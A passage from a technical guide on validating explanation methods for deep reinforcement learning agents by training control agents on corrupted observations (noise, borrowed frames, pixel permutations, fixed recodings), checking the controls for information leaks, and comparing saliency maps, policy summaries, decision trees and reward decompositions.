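where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that don't. Rewards decided by a fair coin give J = 0, and the analysis then predicts drift in no particular direction. But the gains in Qwen show that such a prediction can fail, so a tester who uses random rewards has to check what each control learned. With uninformative observations, the tester can work out the control's highest possible return before training begins.

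### Uninformative observations

Observations are uninformative if their distribution is the same in every state:

O′(o|s) = ν(o) for all s.

Here ν can be any fixed distribution over images. Even an agent with perfect memory and unlimited computing power learns nothing about the state from such observations. Let bₜ(s) be the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to state s at step t, knowing every observation and action so far. Bayes' rule updates this belief from one step to the next:

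bₜ(s) ∝ O′(oₜ|s) · Σᵤ T(s|u, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(u), summing over all states u.

With uninformative observations the first factor is ν(oₜ), which is the same for every s and therefore cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is

bₜ(s) = Σᵤ T(s|u, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(u).

The formula no longer contains the observation. Applying it at every step back to the first shows that the belief depends only on the distribution of starting states and the actions taken since.

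It follows that no policy can beat the best open-loop policy, which carries out a sequence of actions chosen in advance. Suppose the tester draws all the observations for an episode before it starts, together with any random numbers the policy will need. This makes no difference to the agent, because the observations don't depend on what happens in the episode. The list now determines the first action, then the second, and so on to the end. If J(a₀, a₁, …) is the expected return of a fixed sequence of actions, the policy's expected return is an average of J over all possible lists, so

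J(π) = E[J(a₀, a₁, …)] ≤ max J(a₀, a₁, …).

The argument assumes that the agent has no other source of information about the state, such as a separate input showing the latest reward.

A network without memory usually falls short of even this limit. When its input is only fresh noise, nothing distinguishes one step from another, so its action probabilities stay the same throughout the episode. If the best plan is to go left and then right, such a network follows it in at most a quarter of episodes, and it reaches that rate by choosing each direction half the time.

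In some environments, however, an agent with corrupted observations can match the best return possible with normal ones. If the dynamics are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, past actions determine the current state, so an agent with enough memory can act optimally without using its observations. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau make the related point that simulators in general are deterministic programs whose only randomness comes from the seed. The null test therefore needs random starting states or random dynamics, so that a good policy has to respond to its observations.

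### Fixed recodings

A fixed recoding replaces each observation o with g(o), where g is one-to-one and never changes. It hides nothing. For any policy π on the original observations, define a policy on the recoded ones by

π′(a|g(o)) = π(a|o).

The two policies take the same actions in the same situations, so they earn the same expected return. The highest achievable return is therefore unchanged, although a particular network may not learn to reach it. The recoding can remove the familiar structure of an ordinary frame, in which neighbouring pixels show neighbouring places, a ball keeps its shape as it moves, and similar states look alike.

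Fixed recodings are closer than uninformative observations to the shuffled labels that Adebayo and colleagues used. A network can fit such labels because each picture keeps the same one throughout training. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) had already shown how easily networks do this, using random labels for the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights fitted 100% of the training pictures but got 9.78% of new ones right, about chance level. With true labels, it got 89% of new pictures right. A larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels in ImageNet, with no change to its training settings.

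Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also corrupted the pictures and left the labels unchanged. They applied the same pixel shuffle to every picture in one experiment, shuffled each picture differently in another, and replaced each picture with Gaussian noise in a third. The networks still fitted the training set. They began to fit noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still cites these results as part of the puzzle of why large networks generalise.

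An agent with a fixed recoding resembles those networks, since the relation between what it sees and what it should do is strange but consistent. An agent that sees fresh noise has no relation to learn, however long it trains. A recoded control can reach the same return as the real agent, and when it does, a difference between their explanations can't be due to one agent succeeding and the other failing. A difference from a noise control can be due to that. Because the recoded control still relies on its observations, it can't serve as a null for the claim that an agent uses what it sees, but it can for the claim that the agent uses a familiar feature, such as the shape of the ball.

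The analogy with shuffled labels is limited because an agent has no fixed set of examples to memorise. In the random-reward experiments, agents could memorise with one starting state but not with 100, which suggests that memorising quickly becomes difficult. In another task from the same paper, the agent uncovered a hidden MNIST digit piece by piece before naming it, and it needed a larger network to memorise random labels for 10,000 digits. Recodings that leave nothing to generalise from will probably work only in small environments.

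### A maze with two lamps

An environment small enough to solve by hand shows the difference between the two kinds of corruption. An agent stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right, which ends the episode. A cue lamp and a decoy lamp are each lit on the left or the right, independently and with probability ½ for each side. Turning towards the cue earns a reward of 1, and turning away earns 0.

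The observation is four numbers, one for each lamp: left cue, right cue, left decoy and right decoy. Each number is 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. The table lists the four possible states, with a fixed recoding of each observation.

| Cue | Decoy | Real observation | Recoded observation | Rewarded turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | left |
| left | right | 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | left |
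| right | left | 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 | right |
| right | right | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 | right |

With real observations, the agent turns towards the cue every time and its return is 1.0. A correct explanation gives all the importance to the first two numbers and none to the decoy.

Now replace the observation with noise. The agent turns left with some overall probability q, whichever side the cue is on, so its expected return is

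½q + ½(1 − q) = 0.5.

Every policy earns a return of 0.5, as long as the cue is equally likely to be on either side. This is also true if the agent sees a real lamp pattern from another episode. A policy that turns towards the displayed cue then earns 0.5 too, and training doesn't penalise it for doing so. A return of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a control ignores its input.

With the fixed recoding, the agent can again earn 1.0, but only by learning a different rule, which is to turn left if the first and third numbers are equal and right if they differ. Neither number helps alone, since each is 1 in one state that calls for a left turn and in one that calls for a right turn. A policy that only sums weighted inputs can't represent this rule, so the network needs a hidden layer. A correct explanation of this control has to give weight to the numbers that used to show the decoy as well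 as those that showed the cue. A method that still scored only the first two numbers would describe the original maze rather than what the agent learned.

### Five corruptions

A tester can corrupt the observations of an agent that plays from pixels in at least five practical ways. The first three in the table make the observations uninformative, and the last two are fixed recodings.

| Corruption | What it destroys | What it keeps | Can the control be queried on real frames? |
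|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise at every step | All information about the state and all visual structure | Only the size and format of the input | Yes, but it has never seen anything like them |
| The same image at every step | All information and all variation | Only the size and format of the input | Yes, but its response depends largely on its initial weights |
| Real frames from other episodes and times | The link between the frame and the current state | The appearance of real frames | Yes, directly |
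| One fixed permutation of the pixels | Which pixels are neighbours | All information, including each pixel's values | Yes, if the tester permutes the frame and then puts the scores back in place |
| A fixed random image for each state | Any resemblance between similar states | The identity of the state | Not usefully, since the pixels of the random image correspond to nothing in the frame |

The last column matters because a saliency comparison needs maps of the same frames from both agents. A real Pong frame is unfamiliar input to a control trained only on noise, and any difference between its map and the real agent's may be due to that unfamiliarity.

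A constant image makes this worse, because gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the image is black and black is encoded as zero, those weights never change unless the algorithm also uses weight decay. When this control is given a real frame, its first layer still applies its random initial filters, so the comparison becomes a partial version of the weight-randomisation test.

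Borrowed real frames avoid both problems, so they are the best choice when the claim is that an agent uses what it sees. If the tester records the frames while the real agent plays, a control that plays poorly still sees finished tunnels in Breakout as often as the real agent did. Each frame has to come from a random moment of a random episode. If the network takes four frames at once, the tester should borrow all four together so that the ball still appears to move.

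A null needs to replace the observation completely. Permuting the pixels differently at every step produces an image that looks like noise, but it preserves the number of bright pixels, which in Breakout indicates roughly how many bricks are left. Adding noise to the real observation doesn't erase its information either. Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control simulated bodies and added slight noise to their observations, rewards or dynamics. For a humanoid body, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every observation raised one algorithm's average return from 4,072 to 5,464. This was the best of many settings they tried, so it may overstate the benefit, but it shows that an agent can learn well from noisy observations.

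Assigning a random image to each state can also give the control information that the real agent lacks. In Pong, a single frame does not show the ball's velocity, but an image assigned to the full state would identify it, making the control's task easier than the real agent's. Assigning a random image to each observation avoids this, because the image then carries the same information as the observation it replaces.

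Researchers also change the appearance of observations while preserving their meaning, to make agents more reliable. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) passed each frame through a random convolutional layer that they redrew at every training iteration, which changed the colours and textures but left the objects in place. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin, they trained agents on one level and then changed the background. Ordinary agents succeeded in 34.6% of attempts, and agents trained with the random layer in 78.1%. The agents trained with the random layer had learned to depend more on the layout of the level. They make a poor null for an explanation that highlights obstacles, because an accurate explanation should highlight obstacles for them too.

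*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared the explanations of agents trained with and without randomised appearance, which is close to the full test. The agents controlled two types of robot arm that had to find a target. For one type, the saliency maps of agents trained without randomisation highlighted distracting objects, while those of nearly all agents trained with it did not. For the other type, two agents trained without randomisation had very different maps when a distractor was present. One map highlighted the distractor strongly and the other hardly at all, though both agents lost more than 70% of their performance. All the agents in the study had learned the relevant behaviour, so it can't show what a map looks like when there is nothing to explain.

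### When a permutation is not a null

Permuting a frame's pixels makes it unrecognisable to a person but makes no important difference to some networks. In a fully connected layer, every hidden unit has a separate weight for every pixel, and nothing in the layer encodes which pixels are adjacent. If the initial weights are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them is equally likely, the initialisation doesn't favour any arrangement of the pixels.

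Write the first layer as h = Wx and the permuted frame as Px, where P is the matrix that reorders the pixels. Suppose the control happens to start with the weights WPᵀ, which are the original weights in the new order. Then

WPᵀ · Px = Wx,

since PᵀP leaves every pixel in place. The hidden units, and so the outputs, are the same for both networks. Training changes W by a multiple of δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal that reaches the hidden units. It changes the control's weights by the same multiple of δ(Px)ᵀ = δxᵀPᵀ. After the update, the control's weights are still the original weights in the new order, and this remains true after every later update. Because WPᵀ is as likely a starting point as W, training on permuted frames produces the same range of agents as ordinary training, with their inputs reordered.

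*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) establishes this property for supervised learning. It holds for common training algorithms, including Adam, when the initial first-layer weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. For plain gradient descent with Gaussian initial weights, it extends to every rotation of the input vector, so mixing the pixels with a random rotation would not give a null either.

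Extending the result to agents requires a further argument, because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. Suppose both agents use the same random numbers. Their outputs match at the first step, so they take the same action, receive the same reward and reach the same state, which the control receives in permuted form. Their stored training data and next updates therefore also match, apart from the permutation. The argument fails if another part of the training depends on pixel positions, such as random cropping of the frames.

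For the matched pair, the saliency map of the control is the real agent's map with its scores permuted:

e′(Px) = P e(x).

If the permuted agent and the ordinary agent start from independent random weights, their maps will differ even after the tester moves the scores back to their original positions, but only as much as the maps of two ordinary agents trained from different random weights. A tester who treated the permuted agent as a null would reject a good explanation method because of this similarity.

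The maze illustrates the mistake. Suppose the tester swaps the cue inputs with the decoy inputs, so the last two numbers now show the cue. A fully connected network learns to use those numbers, and a correct explanation highlights them. When the tester swaps the scores back, the highlight returns to the cue, which is correct because the agent follows the cue. The recoding in the table is a better control for this network because no reordering of the inputs recovers the original observations.

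Permuting the pixels puts a convolutional network at a disadvantage, because a filter that detects the edge of a ball depends on neighbouring pixels showing neighbouring places. Reordering the filter's few weights can't make up for the permutation, so the permuted control lacks spatial structure that the real agent could use. Li and colleagues constructed a task that a convolutional network can learn from a fixed number of training examples, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows with the square of the number of inputs.

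The saliency method may also depend on which pixels are neighbours. For example, the blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues used would mix unrelated parts of the game if applied to a permuted frame. The tester should blur the real frame before permuting it for the control agent, so that both agents respond to the same change in the game.

### A wrapper for the environment

In practice, a tester doesn't need to alter the game's own code. Khraishi and Okhrati implemented their noise as wrappers, short programs that sit between the environment and the agent and modify what passes through. A wrapper for the null test changes only the observations and passes on actions, rewards and the end of each episode unaltered. In outline:

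```
class CorruptObservation(ObservationWrapper):

    def __init__(self, env, mode, recorded, seed):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.mode, self.recorded, self.seed = mode, recorded, seed
        self.rng = random_generator(seed)
        self.order = self.rng.permutation(env.observation_size)

    def observation(self, obs):
        if self.mode == "noise":
            return self.rng.random_image(obs.shape)
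        if self.mode == "constant":
            return grey_image(obs.shape)
        if self.mode == "borrowed":
            return self.rng.choice(self.recorded)
        if self.mode == "permuted":
            return reorder(obs, self.order)
        if self.mode == "coded":
            code = random_generator(hash(self.seed, obs))
            return code.random_image(obs.shape)
```

The "coded" mode produces a fixed random image for each observation without storing any images. It converts the observation to a number and seeds a random generator with it, so the same frame always gives the same image, but changing a single pixel gives an unrelated one. This works in the maze, which has four observations. In an environment with continuous measurements, an observation may never repeat exactly, and the agent would in effect see fresh noise.

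The wrapper belongs after any step that resizes or stacks frames, because it should replace exactly what the network receives. If it came before the stacking step, the "borrowed" mode would combine four frames from four different episodes, and the ball would jump around the screen as it never does in a real game. The tester has to keep the same permutation and the same seed for the coded images for as long as the control is in use. If the permutation changed after training, even a control that had learned the task perfectly would receive images it had not been trained on.

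## Training control agents and confirming that they are a real null

With the wrapper in place, the tester trains one group of agents in the normal environment and a control group in the corrupted one. This can go wrong if the control agents perform well without any useful observations, or if their observations turn out to contain useful information.

### What to hold equal

Both groups need the same network architecture, learning algorithm, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), number of training steps and number of random seeds. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021) comes close to this match. Its main agent and its baseline share one implementation, but the baseline's task policy, which chooses the type of movement, receives only the current time step as input. The baseline did not do well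 on the more complex tasks.

Training steps should mean environment steps rather than episodes. If an episode lasts 200 steps for the real agent and 20 for the control, 10,000 episodes give the real agent two million steps of experience and the control 200,000.

The control agents also have to train from the same starting states as the real agents. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained agents to throw a ball into a box and tested them from 100 new starting states. Agents trained from a single starting state scored −101 on average, and agents trained from 100 scored −50. If the real agents and the controls trained from different numbers of starting states, that alone could make their explanations differ.

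Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, which predicts the return and guides the policy's learning. The critic's input needs the same corruption as the policy's. If the critic receives the real state, the policy still has no access to that state during play, but an explanation of the critic would no longer be a null.

Once the two groups earn different returns, the tester can't hold everything else equal. In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, the states an agent visits and the returns it collects are effects of the component that changed. Even in the T-maze, where both agents face the same four states, the trained agent receives a reward of 1 almost every time and the control only half the time. A critic will therefore learn to predict about 1 for the trained agent and 0.5 for the control. The tester could avoid this by training both agents offline on the same record of states, actions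 and rewards, changing only the observations, but then neither agent would learn from its own trial and error.

### Success without seeing

Atari games are the clearest example of an agent succeeding without seeing the game. The emulator is deterministic in almost all games, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It stores every history it has played as a branch of a tree, follows the best branch found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. Under an earlier evaluation protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games.

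The paper proposes sticky actions as the remedy. At each step, with probability ς, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action n times, the chance that every change happens on time is (1 − ς)ⁿ. With ς = 0.25, this is about 5.6% for ten changes and 0.3% for twenty. The table compares the average scores of the Brute and a deep Q-network (DQN) in deterministic games and with ς = 0.25.

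| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores drop sharply while the DQN's hardly change. The Brute also has to find a good action sequence in the first place, and in Freeway it didn't, even without sticky actions.

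Sticky actions alter the dynamics, so the real agents have to train with them too. This usually lowers their scores only modestly. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training agents, uses sticky actions by default. They typically lowered the scores of its DQN and of a stronger agent called Rainbow, but Rainbow still outscored DQN.

Random starting states are a weaker remedy, because the game is still deterministic after the start and methods like the Brute still perform well. A control that sees only noise is at a disadvantage to the Brute because it can't tell which start it has been given. But if the starts are nearly alike, one sequence of actions may work for all of them. A common way to vary the start is to wait a random number of steps before play begins, but this has no effect in Freeway.

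For walking robots, a plain rhythm can be enough. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint i to the position

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not. Nothing in the formula depends on the robot's state, so one can compute the whole motion in advance. An optimiser tuned about a dozen numbers using only the return of each episode. Across five simulated bodies and ten seeds, the result was comparable to PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm), whose networks had about 800 times as many parameters. It fell short of SAC (soft actor-critic), the strongest algorithm in the comparison. On a four-legged robot, the open-loop gait reached 0.55 metres per second in simulation and SAC reached 0.81. On the real machine,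 without further training, the figures were 0.36 and 0.04.

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to training the control agents described here. They trained agents to move four simulated bodies using camera images, then replaced the images with pure Gaussian noise. PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, learned policies from the noise that were as good as those from the images. The researchers concluded that the policies were open-loop and recommended substituting noise as a test for this. But the network they describe has no memory, so under fresh noise it draws its actions from one unchanging distribution and can do less than the oscillators. The agents with images did no better, which suggests that they had learned very little from the images.

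In such an environment, neither the real agent nor the control uses what it observes, so the correct explanation is the same for both. A method that described both agents correctly would therefore produce similar explanations and do badly on a null test.

Combat between teams can be similarly predictable. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined a benchmark of 14 battle scenarios from the game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one soldier. They trained open-loop policies, which received only the time step and the agent's identity number. These policies won as often as policies with full observations in several scenarios, and failed to learn a good policy in only four. Their new version of the benchmark randomizes the teams and starting positions in every episode, which prevents open-loop policies from learning successfully.

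Navigation poses a different problem, because an agent without vision can still have useful information. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera but received their position and heading. They reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in unfamiliar houses, compared with 94.0% for an agent with a depth camera. The handicap showed only in their less efficient routes, which scored 62.9 against 83.0 on a scale where 100 means always taking the shortest path. Their success depended on memory, and fell to nearly zero when the researchers limited them to the latest observation.

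### The best return a blind agent can earn

An uneven distribution of states also lets a blind agent succeed. In the T-maze, suppose that the cue is on the left in 90% of episodes. An agent that turns left with probability q, whatever it sees, has an expected return of

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The blind agent's return is largest at q = 1, where it always turns left and earns 0.9, close to the 1.0 that a sighted agent can earn.

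The bias has one advantage. If the tester shows the control real lamp patterns from other episodes, following the displayed cue earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so training pushes the control to ignore its input. A balanced cue creates no such pressure. However, the bias also leaves a gap of only 0.1 in return between a blind agent and a perfect one, which makes a leak hard to notice. A balanced cue is usually better, together with a direct check of whether the control responds to its input.

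A control that really lacks information can't have a higher expected return than the best open-loop policy, which earns 0.9 in this example. If a control's average return exceeds this ceiling by more than chance would explain, it must be getting information. An average of 0.93 over 1,000 episodes, for example, would be about three standard errors above the ceiling. A return below the ceiling doesn't rule out a leak, because the control may receive information that it never learned to use.

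In a larger environment, the tester has to estimate the ceiling by looking for good blind policies. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) used 37 simple baselines that ignore the screen. One acts at random. For each action, there is also one that always repeats it and one that repeats it with some variation. In Asterix, the best baseline scored 650 and the best learning agent 987. In Boxing, they scored −1 and 44. The tester can also train a policy on the time step alone, or search for a good fixed sequence of actions, as the Brute does. These searches can miss the best sequence, so a control that beats their result is worth checking for a leak, but the higher score does not prove there is one.

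### Searching for leaks

The following table lists six ways in which a control may get help despite corrupted observations.

| Possible leak | What the control can gain | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fed to the policy | Evidence of whether its last action worked | Feed it rewards from another episode and see whether its return falls |
| Time step fed to the policy | The timing for a memorised plan | Train a policy on the time step alone and compare returns |
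| Recurrent memory of past actions | The current state, if the dynamics are deterministic | Train a control without memory and compare returns |
| Frame stacking | Facts that no single corrupted frame contains | Predict the state from the whole stack |
| Frames replayed at the same time index | The time, and the state that is usual at that time | Draw frames from random times and see whether the return falls |
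| Episode endings | Facts that carry over from one episode to the next | Clear the memory between episodes and compare returns |

The time step and the memory of past actions give a control agent no information about the state that a plan made in advance couldn't use. They help the agent approach the open-loop ceiling but not exceed it. An agent that also receives rewards as input can exceed the ceiling, because rewards can carry information about the state. In Breakout, the agent can infer from a reward that the ball has just hit a brick, and therefore roughly where the ball is.

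An agent's survival is itself informative. If a pole-balancing agent is still playing at step 100, the pole must be nearly upright. This doesn't raise the ceiling, because a plan made in advance can already assume that the agent has survived so far. The main danger is that the agent's memory carries over into a new episode that resembles the last. This can happen because some training set-ups treat a lost life as the end of an episode, although the game continues from the same position.

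Frame stacking matters mainly when the corruption is partial. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) gave some agents only the current measurement and others the last 32. Those 32 measurements contained enough information to estimate a quantity that neither group observed directly.

**Predicting the state.** A general test is to train a separate network to predict some fact about the state, such as the ball's position, from what the control receives. The tester trains it twice, with different inputs:

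- the time step t and the actions a₀, …, aₜ₋₁;
- the same, plus every observation o₀, …, oₜ and anything else fed to the control.

If the observations are uninformative, the second predictor should do no better than the first on new episodes. Comparing it with chance would be misleading, because in the biased T-maze a predictor that always answers "left" is right 90% of the time without any leak. In a related test on the original StarCraft benchmark, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature and could still predict a trained system's Q-values from the time step, with an error below 10% in all but two scenarios.

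Inputs that look harmless separately can also provide information when combined. The navigation agents of Wijmans and colleagues had no collision sensor, yet a simple classifier could detect from their memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. An agent that tries to move forward and finds its position almost unchanged has probably hit a wall. The predictor therefore has to receive past actions and observations together.

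A predictor may fail because it is too weak, so the tester should also run it on the real observations, where it ought to succeed. A predictor can also miss a code in which every state has its own random image. The images identify the states perfectly, but a predictor trained on some states will fail on others it hasn't seen. The test episodes therefore have to include states from the training episodes.

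To swap observations, the tester copies the game and the agent, including the agent's memory, in the middle of an episode. One copy continues as before, and the other receives observations from a different episode. If both copies use the same random numbers, any difference in their actions comes from the swap.

The real agent's actions should change. If they don't, the agent isn't using its observations, and no null test can distinguish it from a blind agent. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) made a related check by training policies in a deterministic game and then adding randomness, which should hurt a memorised sequence much more than a policy that responds to the screen.

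If a control agent's observations are uninformative, replacing them with other uninformative observations should leave its average return the same. If the return falls, the original observations carried information. A change in the control's actions alone is not evidence of such a leak, because the control can react to noise without gaining anything from it.

Even a real agent can respond to an input it doesn't need. Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor of their trained SAC agents, and performance fell rapidly. When they trained SAC with that noise from the start, it learned to ignore the sensor and still performed well. An explanation that highlights this sensor would therefore be correct for the original agents, even though the task doesn't require it.

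### When the control is also less skilled

A control trained on noise usually plays worse than the real agent. If their saliency maps differ, the cause may be that only the real agent uses the ball, or that it plays better. For example, a weak Q-network may predict low values that vary little from state to state, so its saliency scores will be small everywhere, whichever inputs it uses.

One remedy is to train a competent control agent on a fixed recoding of the input, which keeps the information but removes its familiar form. The recoded task may take longer to learn, so a control trained for as many steps as the real agent may be less skilled. The tester can report two versions of the control, one stopped at the same step as the real agent and the other stopped when it reaches the same return. This control is a suitable null only for claims about a familiar feature.

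The tester can also compare the control with an early checkpoint of the real agent, saved when its return equaled the control's. This checkpoint has the real observations but less skill than the finished agent. If its explanations resemble the finished agent's and differ from the control's, lack of skill is unlikely to explain why the control's explanations differ from the finished agent's.

This works only if the control has learned something, since otherwise the matching checkpoint is almost untrained. The matching checkpoint may also ignore the same information as the control. In the biased T-maze, a real agent may learn to turn left every time before it learns to follow the cue, so its checkpoint at a return of 0.9 would ignore the cue just as the control does. The swap test can detect this. The tester should also re-measure the chosen checkpoint's return on new episodes, because the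 first match may have been luck. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends a second evaluation for a similar reason when researchers report the best score reached during training.

The third remedy is to explain all the agents on a common set of states. Wijmans and colleagues did this to test whether their agents' memories contained maps. They led an untrained network along the path a trained agent had taken, so both received the same inputs in the same order. They then trained a decoder on each network's memory to predict which nearby areas were open floor. The predicted and true maps overlapped by 32.5% on average for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained one, a gap that different routes can't explain.

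A control agent with memory needs to process every frame leading up to a state, since a single frame would leave its memory empty or inconsistent. If all the states come from the real agent's play, many will be unlike those a weak control reaches, so it's fairer to take half from each agent.

Every comparison should use common states, since doing so takes little extra work. But common states don't make the agents equally skilled, so they can't replace the other two remedies. The early checkpoint is worth adding when the control earns clearly more reward than an untrained agent, and the recoded control is worth adding when the claim concerns a particular feature.

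### Acceptance checklist

A control is ready for use as a null for the claim that the real agent uses what it sees if the tester can confirm the following:

1. The real and control agents differ only in their observations, and both groups have the same number of seeds.
2. The environment has enough randomness that the real agent's return is clearly above that of the best blind policy found.
3. The control's return is not above that level by more than chance allows.
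4. Observations do not improve predictions of the state beyond what the time step and past actions allow, while the same predictor succeeds on real observations.
5. Swapping observations changes the real agent's actions and leaves the control's average return unchanged.
6. All agents can be compared on the same states, with their full histories if they have memory.
7. A checkpoint matched on return is available, or the report of the test states that skill remains a possible cause of any difference.

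## Comparing the explanations of real and control agents

Once the control agents pass the checklist, the tester applies one explanation method, with the same settings, to every real and control agent and measures how much the explanations differ. If the tester chooses the wrong inputs or measure, a useless method can produce a large difference, or a good method a small one.

### Choosing states and rendering them

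The tester should collect saved simulator states rather than screenshots, because the tester can edit a state, for example by removing the ball, before the simulator draws the real agent's frame from it. The wrapper can then turn that frame into the control's input. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared the saliency maps of many trained agents on one fixed set of 50 frames. They kept only frames in which every object of interest was visible and no two objects overlapped, since a score at an overlap could belong to either object. The tester should choose the set before looking at any maps, to avoid favouring frames where the real agent's map looks convincing.

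The tester must next decide whether to give all the agents the same frame or give each one an observation from its own environment. A control trained on borrowed frames can receive the same frame as the real agent. Neither choice is ideal for a control trained on noise, because real frames are unfamiliar to it and its own observations contain no ball. If it receives its own observation, the tester can compare only quantities that don't depend on location, such as the total size of the scores.

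If the control agent was trained on permuted pixels, the tester has to undo the permutation in the control's map e′, which gives Pᵀe′, before comparing it with the real agent's map. Otherwise, two maps that would match perfectly once aligned would look unrelated, and a method that just copies the input would seem to pass the test.

When each state has its own random image, the saliency scores can't be mapped back to original positions, because there are none. The tester can still render the state before and after changing it and record how the agent's output changes. This works for any control, but it directly measures the agent's dependence on the state and doesn't test the saliency method. If the control's observations are noise and both renderings use the same random numbers, its output can't change, whatever its network has learned.

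As in the weight test, all the maps of a state should explain the same action. The tester can pick this action in advance by taking the one that most of the real agents choose in that state.

### A measure for each kind of explanation

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. One group is the data-randomisation test, which they trace to two publications. Researchers have reported it only for feature attributions, the family that includes saliency maps. Dembinsky and colleagues expect it to work for other kinds of explanation if a suitable measure of similarity exists. The table lists a possible measure for each kind, but only those for saliency maps have been used in this test.

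| Explanation | Measure | Value to expect by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Rank correlation and structural similarity | Near 0 for pure noise, much higher for sparse frames |
| Policy summary | Share of selected moments in common | k/N for k moments out of N |
| Decision tree | Agreement on held-out states | Depends on how often each action occurs |
| Reward decomposition | Difference in each component's share | Depends on the rewards |

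**Saliency maps.** Rank correlation needs care when most of the frame is background. Suppose that a fraction p of the pixels have positive scores in both maps, that all the others score exactly zero, and that the positive scores in one map are unrelated to those in the other. In a large frame, the rank correlation is then

(1 − p) / (1 − p + p²/3).

For p = 0.05 this comes to 0.999, which makes the two maps look almost identical even though they agree only on where the background is. If the tester computes the correlation over the object pixels alone, it falls to about zero, as it should.

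Another solution is to add up the scores by object. Beylier and colleagues call the result an attention profile. In a simplified form, the entry for object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σᵢ Rᵢ(x),

where Rᵢ(x) is the score of pixel i in frame x, the inner sum covers the pixels of the object, and N is the number of frames. For Pong, this reduces each agent's 50 maps to five numbers, one each for the ball, the two paddles and the two displayed scores. The tester can then measure the ordinary distance between two agents' profiles. The sum favours large objects, but it does so equally for every agent that receives the same frames.

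Maps can also resemble each other because the game always has the same layout. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) addresses a similar problem, where two AI agents' outputs look alike because they share a format, by describing a baseline equal to the average similarity of randomly paired outputs. For maps, the tester would compare the real agent's map of one frame with the control's map of another. If each map is a vector u or v of length 1, the average cosine similarity over all pairings is the dot product of the two mean vectors, ū · v̄. Only similarity above this level shows that the two agents' maps respond alike to each frame.

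**Policy summaries.** HIGHLIGHTS rates a state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values and normally selects moments from the agent's own play. Summaries of two agents would therefore have no moments in common, so the tester should have both agents rate the same pool of N states and take the top k from each. Two unrelated selections of 20 states from 1,000 share 0.4 states on average. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, it makes sense to count two selected states as a match if they are within a few frames of each other, and to recalculate the chance level for that rule.

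**Decision trees.** The tester fits a tree to each agent and counts how often two trees choose the same action in states that neither was fitted to. Two agents that each press one button 80% of the time, independently of each other, agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of states. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A low value may only reflect a difference in the agents' behavior, which any accurate tree would copy. The more common measure, for which Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 publications, is a tree's agreement with the network it imitates. This measure is of little use in a null test because a single-leaf tree perfectly imitates a control that always turns left. The tester should therefore also compare which features the trees use in their branching rules.

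**Reward decompositions.** The relevant quantity is how much each component contributes to the preference for action a over a′:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, a′), with share |Δ_c| / Σ|Δ_c|.

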